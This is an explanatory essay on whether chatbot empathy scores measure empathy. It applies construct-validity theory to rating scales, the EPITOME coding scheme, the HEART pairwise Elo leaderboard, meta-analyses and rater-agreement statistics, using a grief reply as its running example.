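# Can Empathy in Conversational AI Be Measured? The Construct Validity of Chatbot Empathy Scores

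## What a chatbot empathy score could be a measure of

Today's widely used chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Many people write to these chatbots when they are grieving, anxious or lonely. Researchers, clinicians and developers score the replies for empathy, usually by having people or another LLM rate them on a short scale. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) notes that raters consistently judge chatbot replies more empathic than human-written ones.

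Whether chatbot empathy scores measure empathy is a question of construct validity. A construct is an attribute, such as intelligence, anxiety or empathy, that researchers cannot observe directly and instead infer from indicators. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the named construct.

A chatbot empathy score could describe the chatbot, the reply it wrote, or the reply's effect on the person who received it. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their father died in March, that they still can't open his last emails, and that their sister thinks they should be over it. The chatbot replies that it is so sorry, that grief has no schedule, and that leaving the emails unread may be a way of still having something from him to read. A rater gives the reply 4 out of 5 for empathy. Evidence that this rating accurately describes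 the reply may not show that it accurately describes the chatbot or the effect on the grieving person.

### Reliability, validity and the network of expected relations

An empathy score has to be reliable before it is worth asking what it measures. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that would recur with other raters, items or occasions. If one rater gives a reply a 4, a second rater gives it a 2, and the first rater gives it a 3 a week later, the 4 carries little information. Even reliable scores may measure something other than empathy. For example, ten raters could agree perfectly on a reply to a grieving user because they all like long replies.

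*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses tests for which no outside standard is good enough to settle what they measure. Its example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but not for claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might equally measure academic ambition, and ambitious students may sweat over a failed exam too. X also correlates .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the student's tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes the ambition explanation hard to defend.

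Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws, exact or statistical, that ties a construct to other constructs and to observable things a "nomological network". A construct gets its meaning from its place in that network, so people who hold different networks cannot settle a dispute with the same data. If psychologist A uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault, while psychologist B includes repressed hostility, the findings that persuade B to accept a test will lead A to doubt it. Much of the disagreement over whether chatbots are empathic has this form.

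The evidence comes in several kinds. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same construct, such as between a trained coder's score for the grief reply and the mourner's own. Discriminant evidence shows that the score differs from measures of other constructs. If empathy ratings rise and fall in step with grammar ratings, they add no information. Criterion evidence links the score to an outcome or behaviour outside the test, such as whether the mourner goes on to say more or eventually opens the emails.

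Correlations like these can put rough bounds on validity. Suppose empathy ratings correlated .40 with reply length, and everyone agreed that length is no part of empathy. Squaring the correlation, as Cronbach and Meehl do in a parallel example about creativity and arithmetic, gives .16, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the ratings would be irrelevant to empathy. If the ratings also correlated .60 with an imperfect but relevant measure, the tentative minimum for the relevant share would be 36 per cent. The relevant share would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent, so the ratings could not simply be called valid or invalid.

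Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. On this view, a score of 4 out of 5 could be good grounds for choosing between two drafts of a reply but poor grounds for putting the chatbot on a crisis line. Messick also named two persistent threats to validity: construct underrepresentation, where the assessment leaves out part of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance, where scores vary reliably with something outside it. What falls outside depends on how the construct is defined. In Messick's example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that an American teachers' council wrote into its standards. Similarly, graceful prose contaminates a measure of how well a chatbot infers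 feelings, but some of it may belong in a measure of how much care a reply conveys.

### Four candidate constructs

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into three parts, which Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024) set out in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy is sharing the other person's feelings while knowing whose feelings they are. Empathic concern, which some writers call motivational empathy, is caring about the other person's welfare and wanting to help.

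All three describe the one who empathizes. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that this leaves a gap when raters are judging a piece of text, and two further constructs fill it. Expressed empathy is what a message says or does that conveys understanding and care. Perceived empathy is how understanding and caring someone judges a message to be, or how understood and cared for they feel on receiving it. Affective empathy and empathic concern can share a row here, since both are inner states that a transcript does not show.

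| Construct | Where the attribute lies | What "4 out of 5" would mean for the grief reply |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to feel with others (affective empathy, empathic concern) | The chatbot | The chatbot shares some of the grief, or cares what becomes of the mourner |
| Skill at inferring feelings (cognitive empathy) | The chatbot | The chatbot worked out what this mourner feels, and would do as well with others |
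| Expressed empathy | The text | The reply contains language that conveys understanding and care |
| Perceived empathy | The person reading | The mourner felt understood and cared for |

A rating of a chatbot's text is almost no evidence that the chatbot can feel, because a system that feels and one that does not could produce the same paragraph. In people, feelings are linked to many behaviours. For example, someone who grieves with a friend loses sleep, cancels plans and cries. Researchers have no accepted set of such links for language models, and the dispute over machine consciousness is partly about what those links would be. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, sets the strictest requirements for claims that a model works the way a human mind does. These include experiments that alter the model's internals to test whether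 the supposed mechanism produces the behaviour. Success would establish a mechanism, but whether it comes with any feeling would remain a separate question.

Skill at inferring feelings is easier to test, because a researcher can compare the model's account of what the mourner feels with what the mourner reports feeling. Psychologists tried something similar in the "empathy" tests of the early 1950s, in which a judge briefly observed someone and then predicted that person's answers to a questionnaire. But Cronbach and Meehl cite a mathematical analysis showing that the scores depended on traits of the judge that affected how the judge saw everybody, so a high score didn't prove that the judge had read a particular person's cues. A chatbot that tells every bereaved writer they probably feel guilty could also score well, if guilt is common enough. It would be better evidence of skill if the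 model could tell apart two mourners in similar circumstances who feel different things.

Expressed empathy is a property of a text, and validity theory allows measuring such a property. Messick says explicitly that scores may describe objects, and gives the quality of artistic products as an example. Trained coders who apply explicit definitions should agree, and scores should change when the content does: deleting the sentence about the unread emails should lower the reply's score, and swapping a plain word for a fancy one should not. But it takes care to measure only the text. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) defines empathic communication as acknowledging and responding sensitively to a person's emotions, experiences and perspectives with the goal of making that person feel understood. A goal belongs to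 a speaker, and the paper warns that nobody can observe intentions in a transcript. One of the rating frameworks it examines even includes a question about how much effort the responder put into writing. The answer is a reasonable guess about a person's motive, but it is unclear what it measures when the responder is a language model.

Perceived empathy is the effect of a message on the person who receives it, so the mourner's own report comes close to being the construct. Cronbach and Meehl remark that a psychiatrist's rating of "compulsive rigidity" is supposed to mean more than "social stimulus value to psychiatrists", but perceived empathy is a kind of stimulus value. The mourner's report should still be consistent across differently worded questions and reflect more than general liking for the chatbot. Kumar and colleagues reproduce items on which outside raters judge how far reading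 the response would make the discloser feel understood. Such a judgment is a forecast about someone else, which a researcher can compare with what the discloser says. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, call the recipient's evaluation the more central question and observe that highly proficient expressions of empathy could still leave the receiver unmoved.

Perceived empathy also raises the problem of coaching. A developer who tunes a model until its ratings go up has in effect coached it for the test. Cronbach and Meehl repeat the rule that coaching leaves a test's validity intact if it improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but counts against that validity if it improves only the score. For a chatbot, the equivalent of better schoolwork would be that the people receiving its replies feel better understood.

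### The objection that a system without feelings cannot empathize

The psychologist Anat Perry made the objection in a short article, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). Perry noted that people respond well to an empathic message until they learn that an AI produced it, and offered two explanations. The first is that once people know where the words came from, they no longer feel that anyone shares their pain or joy. The second is that human empathy takes effort, so receiving it tells people that they matter to someone, whereas a chatbot's empathy requires none.

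Rubin and colleagues, Perry among them, argue that an expression of empathy carries information because empathizing takes time and emotional energy. People have limited amounts of both, often avoid empathizing when they can, and empathize mostly with those close to them. A friend who writes the grief reply at midnight therefore gives the mourner reason to expect support next month too. A chatbot's reply gives less reason to expect this, because the chatbot would have answered anyone else with the same enthusiasm. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) argues that genuine empathy changes what the recipient expects about closeness and future commitment, and that it does so less well once it takes little effort or is automated.

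Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, make a more ambitious case, confined to medical care. They accept that AI may become very good at cognitive empathy and may represent patients' emotions accurately. But they describe clinical empathy as an emotion-guided effort to imagine what a moment, such as hearing a cancer diagnosis, means to a particular patient. The clinician's own emotional resonance directs attention to what matters in the case, and a wish to help keeps it there. In their view, an AI system has no such wish, so even when its output matches what an empathic doctor would say, the match is accidental. They also argue that the known benefits of clinical empathy (patients disclose more, follow treatment more often, and cope better with bad news) depend on the patient's sense that someone is paying attention and is worried.

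Montemayor and colleagues say their argument would apply even to a conscious artificial system, because such a system would still lack the social and emotional motivation that guides a carer's attention. They expressly do not rest the argument on qualia, the felt quality of experience. They also reject the compromise of calling the machine version "empathy*", a functional stand-in that is good enough for practical use. They would rather call it AI feedback on emotions, partly because they fear that using the word "empathy" will lower what patients expect of human staff.

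The step about accident looks like the weak one. If a system picked out what mattered to patients in thousands of varied cases, it would be odd to call that "accidental", unless the word simply means "without an intention to help". In that case, the argument assumes the disputed point about what empathy requires. The picture of AI as applying rules to cases also predates current chatbots and fits them poorly. The claim about motivation still stands, because it does not depend on that picture.

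### Measuring communication without attributing feelings

The usual reply openly sets aside whether a chatbot feels empathy and looks at what it says instead. Inzlicht and colleagues decline to debate whether a language model can be empathic. They write of "expressions of empathy" throughout and ask when these help or harm the people who receive them. Kumar and colleagues also study how words may make someone feel empathized with, rather than empathy as a trait. Similarly, a reader can judge a condolence letter without knowing whether its writer felt grief. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026), the protocol for a review of the health literature, adds that health care usually defines empathy in cognitive terms, as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Requiring an AI to feel as well would hold it to a stricter standard than health care commonly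 applies to its own staff.

This reply works for expressed and perceived empathy, but it limits what researchers can claim. A researcher who has measured only the text can report that it conveyed care, but not that the chatbot is more empathic than the doctors. More generally, Lin calls it a category error to base claims about a model's own psychology on evidence that is only good enough for using the model as a research tool. The reply also doesn't help with cognitive empathy, where the evidence has to be accuracy about particular people.

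Montemayor and colleagues' argument bears directly on the capacity to feel with others, especially empathic concern. They grant that inferential skill is possible and don't address expressed empathy. Their argument applies to perceived empathy only through their claim that patients must believe someone cares in order to benefit, and they say research would have to test whether an openly artificial source could bring the same benefits. Perry's argument about the effort empathy takes is mostly about perceived empathy. It implies that the same words will count for less once people believe a machine wrote them, and Gueorguieva and colleagues cite several experiments that found this.

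Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, answer that attitudes can change. They cite an experiment in which researchers led participants to believe that an AI had a caring motive, a manipulative motive or none. Participants who believed in the caring motive perceived the AI as more empathetic. This supports the claim that attitudes can change, but it also means that a perceived-empathy score depends partly on what the rater believes about the source. Studies that hide the source therefore measure perceived empathy under different conditions from studies that reveal it. Tagesson and Stenseke's answer to the point about what empathy demands of the giver is less convincing. It relies on a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug a member of another group. That study changed the givers' beliefs, but giving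 a hug would still take their time.

How much this matters for a given score depends on how the score will be used. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) contrasts an AI care assistant, whose patients need to feel helped, with mental health therapy and long-term treatment of chronic illness, where many hold that patients must feel cared for by someone with a genuine motive to help. A sound measure of expressed empathy might be enough for the assistant. In therapy, the evidence would also have to include the patient's own perception. Some people think the motive itself must be real, and rating a transcript cannot measure that.

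## How chatbot empathy is scored now

Researchers score a chatbot's replies by rating them on a scale, coding what they contain, or asking which of two replies is better. The same reply can do well under one method and poorly under another. The reply to the mourner will serve as a test case: "I'm so sorry. Grief has no schedule, and leaving the emails unread may be a way of still having something from him to read."

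### A single rating from 1 to 5

The most common method is to ask raters one question with five possible answers. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, used it on 195 medical questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians volunteer answers. In December 2022 they pasted each question into a fresh session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and saved the reply. Three health professionals from a team of five read each question with the physician's answer and the chatbot's, in random order and with identifying phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" removed. They picked the better answer, then rated each one for the quality of its information and for "the empathy or bedside manner provided". The empathy scale ran from "not empathetic" (1) to "very empathetic" (5), and the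 researchers averaged the three ratings for each answer.

ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.65 for empathy, compared with 2.15 for the physicians'. The share of answers averaging 4 or more was 45.1 per cent for ChatGPT and 4.6 per cent for the physicians. Raters preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6 per cent of 585 evaluations.

If two raters called the grief reply "empathetic" and one called it "moderately empathetic", it would score (4 + 4 + 3) / 3, or 3.67, about the same as ChatGPT's average. It would also score 3.67 if two raters found it very empathetic (5) and one found it not empathetic at all (1).

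The percentage difference between two average ratings also depends on where the scale starts. Ayers and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5 and report that the physicians' answers were 41 per cent less empathetic than the chatbot's. If the same ratings were numbered from 0 to 4, the averages would be 2.65 for the chatbot and 1.15 for the physicians, a difference of 57 per cent. The gap of 1.5 points is safer to quote because it is the same on both scales.

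A bigger problem is that the question covers both empathy and bedside manner, and the published procedure defines neither. The two differ, since a doctor can be courteous without understanding what worries the patient. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that they had not validated the measure and that the raters were coauthors of the paper. They also acknowledge that raters may have mistaken length for empathy, because the chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52.

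The worry about coauthors seems unfounded. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeats the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's answers as more empathic. A count of specific behaviours showed that the chatbot's answers contained more validation, more praise for seeking help and less directive language.

The five labels Ayers's team used to rate GPT-3.5 are still in use. *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapted them to compare eight chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 48 mental health questions. The labels were the same, but the raters answered a different question from Ayers's raters: whether an answer would make a potential user feel understood, respected and supported. They settled disagreements by discussion instead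 of averaging. Two psychiatrists gave 54.2 per cent of Gemini's answers a 4 or 5. Two volunteers without medical training, who rated from a user's point of view, gave only 27.1 per cent of them those scores and ranked DeepSeek-V3 first instead.

### Rating whether a reply shows understanding

*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018), which predates ChatGPT, used a narrower item. It introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 24,850 short conversations in which one crowd worker described a situation where they had felt a particular emotion, such as pride or loneliness, and another replied. The model being tested took the listener's place and saw the conversation so far, but not the emotion label. Crowd workers then rated whether its responses "show understanding of the feelings of the person talking about their experience", from 1 ("not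 at all") through 3 ("somewhat") to 5 ("very much"). Each model received at least 100 ratings. Relevance and fluency were rated separately.

The grief reply could score higher on this question than on the Ayers item. Its remark about the emails is a guess at what the mourner feels, which is what the question is about, so a rater might give it a 5. A long, courteous reply listing bereavement services might get a 4 for bedside manner but a 2 on this question.

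In 2018 the human listeners' own replies still scored higher, averaging 4.19 against 4.03 for the best model. That model picked its replies from a stock of human-written ones, and the researchers had tried giving it a hint, either the emotion or the topic that a classifier detected in the conversation. The topic hint produced the 4.03 and the emotion hint 3.93, a difference within the margin of error. Still, if the item measured only understanding of feelings, the emotion hint should have helped more. Raters may also have been rewarding replies that simply fitted the conversation.

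### Coding what a reply does

Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, use a framework called EPITOME. Coders look for three things in a reply and mark each as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2), instead of rating their overall impression. The examples below come from the paper and respond to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack.

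| Code | Weak (1) | Strong (2) | The grief reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: expressing warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" | 2, for "I'm so sorry" |
| Interpretations: conveying an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" | 2, for the remark about the emails |
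| Explorations: asking about feelings or experiences the person has not mentioned | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" | 0, because it asks nothing |

A strict coder might lower the score for "I'm so sorry" to 1 because it is a stock phrase. Adding the question "Are you afraid of what the last one says?" would raise the third code from 0 to 2. A reply that only gives advice or facts gets 0 on all three codes, however useful it is.

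Sharma and colleagues trained eight crowd workers through phone calls and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. The workers scored 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer-support network, and highlighted the words that justified each score. The highlights make the scores easier to check than an impression rated from 1 to 5, because anyone who disputes a score can look at the words it was based on.

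The three codes do not work as equal scales, however. Across both sites combined, coders found a strong emotional reaction in 6 per cent of replies and a strong interpretation in 26 per cent. They marked an interpretation as weak in only 3 per cent, so in practice that code was close to a yes-or-no judgment. A researcher who adds the codes into a total out of 6 treats a 2 as worth the same on every code.

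Sharma and colleagues designed EPITOME to measure the empathy that human supporters express, and some of its definitions don't suit chatbots. It defines emotional reactions as emotions the supporter experienced on reading the post, but a coder rating a chatbot can record only the words. It also counts a description of a similar experience, such as having anxiety attacks oneself, as a strong interpretation, which scores 2. A chatbot that wrote "I lost my father too" would get that score even though the statement is false.

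A language model can also do the coding. Sharma and colleagues trained one on the coded replies, and its codes matched the human ones in 80 to 88 per cent of TalkLife cases. This is less impressive for interpretations, because a program that coded every reply 0 would match the human codes about 78 per cent of the time.

### Choosing the better of two replies

*HEART* (2026) is a benchmark that uses choices between replies instead of ratings on a scale. It contains 300 unfinished emotional-support conversations. Of these, 280 come from an existing collection in which crowd workers, after brief training, supported people through problems such as grief, conflict and money trouble. For the other 20, a language model rewrote the help-seeker's lines to make them hostile. For each conversation, 16 language models and three people from a pool of 12 each wrote the next reply, which had to be one to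 three sentences long.

Human judges then saw two replies to the same conversation without knowing who had written them. They chose the one that best continued the conversation in a natural and empathic way, rated how much better it was, and gave a reason. Five judges considered each pair. LLM judges made the same kind of choice using a rubric with five dimensions: sounding like a thoughtful human, acknowledging feelings, tracking the details of the situation, moving the conversation forward, and staying within the supporter's role.

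Under this method, the grief reply's score depends on which reply it is compared with. It would probably win every vote against "Sorry to hear that, have you tried talking to someone?", but the judges might split three to two in either direction if the alternative were "Your sister's wrong. What was he like?"

When *HEART* compared replies from people and models, human judges chose the model's reply in 46.8 per cent of comparisons and the person's in 35.8 per cent, with 17.4 per cent tied. Excluding ties, the models won 57 per cent, well below the 78.6 per cent that Ayers's raters gave ChatGPT. Among other differences between the studies, the *HEART* writers were trying to give emotional support and the models could not write longer replies than they did, whereas Ayers's physicians were volunteers quickly answering medical questions.

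The models may still have had an advantage, because they were instructed to acknowledge feelings. The human writers' instructions, as the paper lists them, called for a natural, speech-like tone and respect for boundaries but did not mention feelings.

### From choices to ratings

Counting wins is unfair if some competitors face harder opponents, so *HEART* uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking from paired comparisons. It assigns each competitor a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the probability that A's reply wins is

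P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices, with an emphatic win counting for more than a narrow one. A second formula puts the strengths on the Elo scale, familiar from chess:

rating = 1500 + 400 × (strength − average strength) / ln 10

Under these formulas, the expected win rate depends only on the gap between two ratings, and a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. GPT-5 has the highest rating, 1611.8, and the row labelled "Best Human" has 1510.0, a gap of 101.8 points. The odds in GPT-5's favour are therefore 10^(101.8/400), or about 1.80 to 1. On these ratings, GPT-5 would win 1.80 / 2.80, or about 64 per cent, of contests against the best human reply, and the human reply would win more than a third.

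An Elo rating measures how a chatbot compares with its competitors, not how much empathy it shows. The average is fixed at 1500, so if every competitor's replies became equally more perceptive, no rating would change. Ratings from leaderboards with different competitors also can't be compared.

Even the 64 per cent may be only approximate, because the paper's reporting is inconsistent. The leaderboard gives GPT-5 an overall win rate of 85.9 per cent, but its rating implies a win rate of only 82 per cent against the weakest entry and less against the others, so the two columns almost certainly don't come from the same choices. According to the paper, the win rates come from the LLM judges, but one passage describes the ratings as built from annotators' choices and another treats the leaderboard as a model-based evaluation. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of human judges (15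 or eight) and whether judges could declare a tie. The human row is unclear too, because the methods section defines "Average Human" as the top-scoring reply to each conversation, which seems to be what the leaderboard calls "Best Human".

Some of the paper's authors work for Hippocratic AI, whose own model, Polaris 4.0, came second with 1604.0. By the same formula, the 7.8-point gap between it and GPT-5 amounts to a win rate of only 51 per cent. The paper praises Polaris for combining high scores with speeds suited to healthcare voice agents. This is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test, though it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong. The paper recommends against using its scores in marketing without clearly documenting the test conditions. Developers have since released several newer models, which the ranking doesn't include.

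### What the pooled studies found

Two meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, found that raters score AI-written replies higher for empathy than human-written ones. Both report the gap as a standardized difference, which is the difference between the two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. This lets researchers combine results from 5-point and 10-point scales.

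*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbots with health workers on real patients' questions. Thirteen favoured AI, and the two exceptions both concerned dermatology. The review could pool 13 studies, including one of the two exceptions, all using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. It obtained a standardized difference of 0.87, which it translates as a 73 per cent chance that a chatbot's reply would seem more empathic than a practitioner's in a head-to-head comparison. The difference was 1.03 for GPT-4 alone and 0.51 for GPT-3.5, though the margin of error for GPT-3.5 included zero.

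The average hides a great deal of variation between studies, 97 per cent of which chance does not explain. Raters in different studies also answered different questions, as a selection of the studies shows.

| What raters judged | Whose replies the chatbot's were compared with | Standardized difference (positive favours AI) |
|---|---|---|
| "Empathy", with no further wording | Patient relations officers | 2.08 |
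| Empathy or bedside manner | Physicians on Reddit | 1.91 |
| How empathetic or friendly the reply was | Physicians | 1.44 |
| Empathic concern | Mental health professionals | 0.97 |
| Respect, communication, compassion and emotional connection | Physicians answering questions about autism | 0.80 |
| Whether empathy was a reason for finding a draft useful | Physicians, nurses and frontline staff | 0.48 |
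| Understanding and care for the patient's concerns | Rheumatologists | 0.23 |
| Level of empathy demonstrated | Dermatologists | −0.99 |

Standardizing puts these scores in the same units, but a rating of friendliness still doesn't measure empathic concern. Differences in wording may explain some of the spread, but the health workers, the patients' questions and the raters also varied. In one study, the chatbot's advantage over clinicians shrank and was no longer statistically significant when its replies were brief. Thirteen studies are too few to separate these influences. The 0.87 is therefore better evidence that raters tend to prefer something about chatbot replies than of how much more empathy those replies express.

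The second meta-analysis covers empathic replies more generally. Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry reviewed 23 studies in *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), and a short companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, pools results from this literature. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite the pooled estimate as a Hedges' g (a standardized difference corrected for small samples) of 0.54, from 19 effect sizes. By the conversion Howcroft and colleagues used, 0.54 would mean that the AI reply is rated higher about 65 per cent of the time. Gueorguieva and colleagues found slightly smaller gaps with their own raters, between 0.37 and 0.45, for three models from different developers, so the result does not depend on ChatGPT.

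According to the APS Observer's *Teaching* column, the most common design in the 23 studies was to collect replies to written descriptions of people who needed support and have a separate group rate the replies. The review also found that ratings drop when people think an AI wrote a text, as Perry had noted, so the pooled figure may not hold for openly labelled chatbots.

### How much validation stands behind the scores

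Fourteen of the 15 studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review used unvalidated measures, mostly a single question written for that study. Only three of the 15 reported testing reliability.

The exception used the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) scale, which has a record of validation in health care. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (Muthukumar, 2025) describes how patients use the scale to rate a practitioner on ten behaviours, such as "letting you tell your story" and being interested in them as a whole person. Each item is worth 1 to 5 points, so totals run from 10 to 50.

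The study, however, gave the scale to stand-ins instead of patients who had just had a consultation. The stand-ins read answers by ChatGPT and by neurologists to four common questions from patients' emails. They could judge whether an answer seemed to show understanding of a concern, but not whether the neurologist let them tell their story, because they had no story to tell and never met the neurologist. If validity belongs to a use of a score, as Messick argued, the scale's good record with patients does not automatically extend to stand-ins. A stranger reading the two sentences of the grief reply would likewise have to guess at several of the ten items or leave them blank.

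The chatbot's lead on CARE was only 1.38 points, a standardized difference of 0.15 and the smallest among the pooled studies that favoured AI. One study with four questions, an older model and the wrong kind of rater is too little evidence to conclude that the advantage nearly disappears on a proper scale.

Researchers keep creating their own scales. For Muthukumar's proposed "Chatbot Compassion Quotient", 30 people rated replies to nine scenarios from 1 ("not at all compassionate") to 5 ("very compassionate"). ChatGPT and Claude each scored 4.1, and health professionals scored 2.6. Muthukumar drew the scenarios from the psychology literature and had clinicians screen them, which is some evidence that they are suitable for showing compassion but doesn't establish what people are responding to when they choose a 4. Other approaches include SENSE-7, which collects people's ratings of their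 own conversations with a chatbot; the multi-item Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS); and human empathy questionnaires that the models themselves answer.

Weak validation is common across AI research. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2 per cent defined what they set out to measure, though almost half of those definitions were contested, and that 53.4 per cent offered some evidence of construct validity. The standard for "some evidence" was low, since it was enough for a benchmark's creators to suggest that their design better captured what users intend. Howcroft and colleagues' one in 15 uses a stricter standard, counting only the use of an instrument that others had already validated, so the two figures do not show that validation is worse in empathy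 research.

The health studies do better on statistics. Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, whereas nearly all the studies in Howcroft's review tested whether the gap in ratings was larger than chance would produce. But such a test cannot show what the ratings measure. Bean and colleagues report that 81.3 per cent of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with a correct answer, which empathy researchers cannot do because a reply to a grieving person has no single correct answer.

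Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers define precisely what they are measuring and score its components separately. EPITOME meets both recommendations, and the Ayers item meets neither. *HEART* meets them only in part, because its LLM judges used a rubric with five dimensions while its human judges were told only to choose the more natural and empathic reply. The two groups agreed on roughly four in five comparisons, but they had been told to judge somewhat different things.

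## Whether raters agree: experts, crowds and language models

Raters agree fairly often by chance, so agreement on four comparisons in five is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose two raters read 100 replies to grieving people, mark each one empathic or not, and each call 90 of them empathic. If they marked the replies at random, both would say "empathic" 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would say "not empathic" 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). They would therefore agree on about 82 replies in 100 without reading any of them. If they actually agree on 86, that is only four more than expected by chance.

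Kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement that raters achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each rater had called half the replies empathic, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and the same 86 per cent observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

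Ratings of chatbot empathy are likely to be lopsided, because nearly all chatbot replies to distressed people are warm. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two LLM judges coded about 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts. Each of three soothing behaviours, such as describing the writer's feelings as understandable, appeared in 80 to 93 per cent of replies. Two raters who marked every reply as soothing would agree perfectly, but their agreement would not show whether they could tell soothing replies from others.

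For ratings on a scale with several points, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. With the usual squared weights, a 5 against a 3 counts four times as heavily as a 5 against a 4. Researchers also use Krippendorff's alpha, which handles any number of raters, and the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects differences between the replies.

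### What averaging several raters can fix

Even when single raters are unreliable, their average may not be. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from r, the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one rater's reliability is 0.35, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.62 and the average of ten has 0.84.

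This matters for validity because unreliable scores hide real relationships. The formula for this weakening, which psychologists call attenuation, is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

Suppose the empathy of a reply truly correlates 0.60 with how much the mourner later discloses, and that the measure of disclosure has a reliability of 0.80. A researcher who used the single rater above would see a correlation of only about 0.32. With ten raters, it would be about 0.49. A weak correlation between empathy scores and some outcome may therefore be due to unreliable ratings.

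Spearman–Brown assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If they all overrate long replies, the formula counts the shared mistake as reliability.

### Experts, crowds and models on the same conversations

Kumar and colleagues examined which raters agree with one another, using 200 text conversations in which one party described a problem and a person tried to help. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets and applied each dataset's own rating framework, for a total of 21 sub-components. Rashkin's framework has three questions, and EPITOME has three codes. Perceived Empathy has nine questions, mostly about how a reply would make the discloser feel. Lend an Ear, which was new, has six questions about what the supporter did, including whether they gave unsolicited advice or dismissed the other party's emotions.

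Three of the paper's authors served as the experts: two senior communication professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. The crowd raters were online workers, and between one and 11 of them rated each conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored everything, using prompts that contained a description of the framework and three examples scored by experts. The three models gave similar results, so the main analysis uses Gemini.

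The table gives weighted kappas for some of the sub-components. The first column of figures is the median kappa of the three expert pairs. The other two columns compare the crowd and Gemini with the median of the three experts' scores.

| What raters judged | Expert with expert | Experts with crowd | Experts with LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
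| Explorations: asking about experiences and feelings (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Would make the discloser feel understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Understanding of the person's feelings (Rashkin's empathy item) | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
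| Interpretations: conveying understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Median of all 21 sub-components | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Experts agreed most about explicit features of a reply, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed much less about whether a reply conveyed understanding, which is closer to what most people mean by empathy. So the most reliable scores in these frameworks don't measure the most important parts of the construct.

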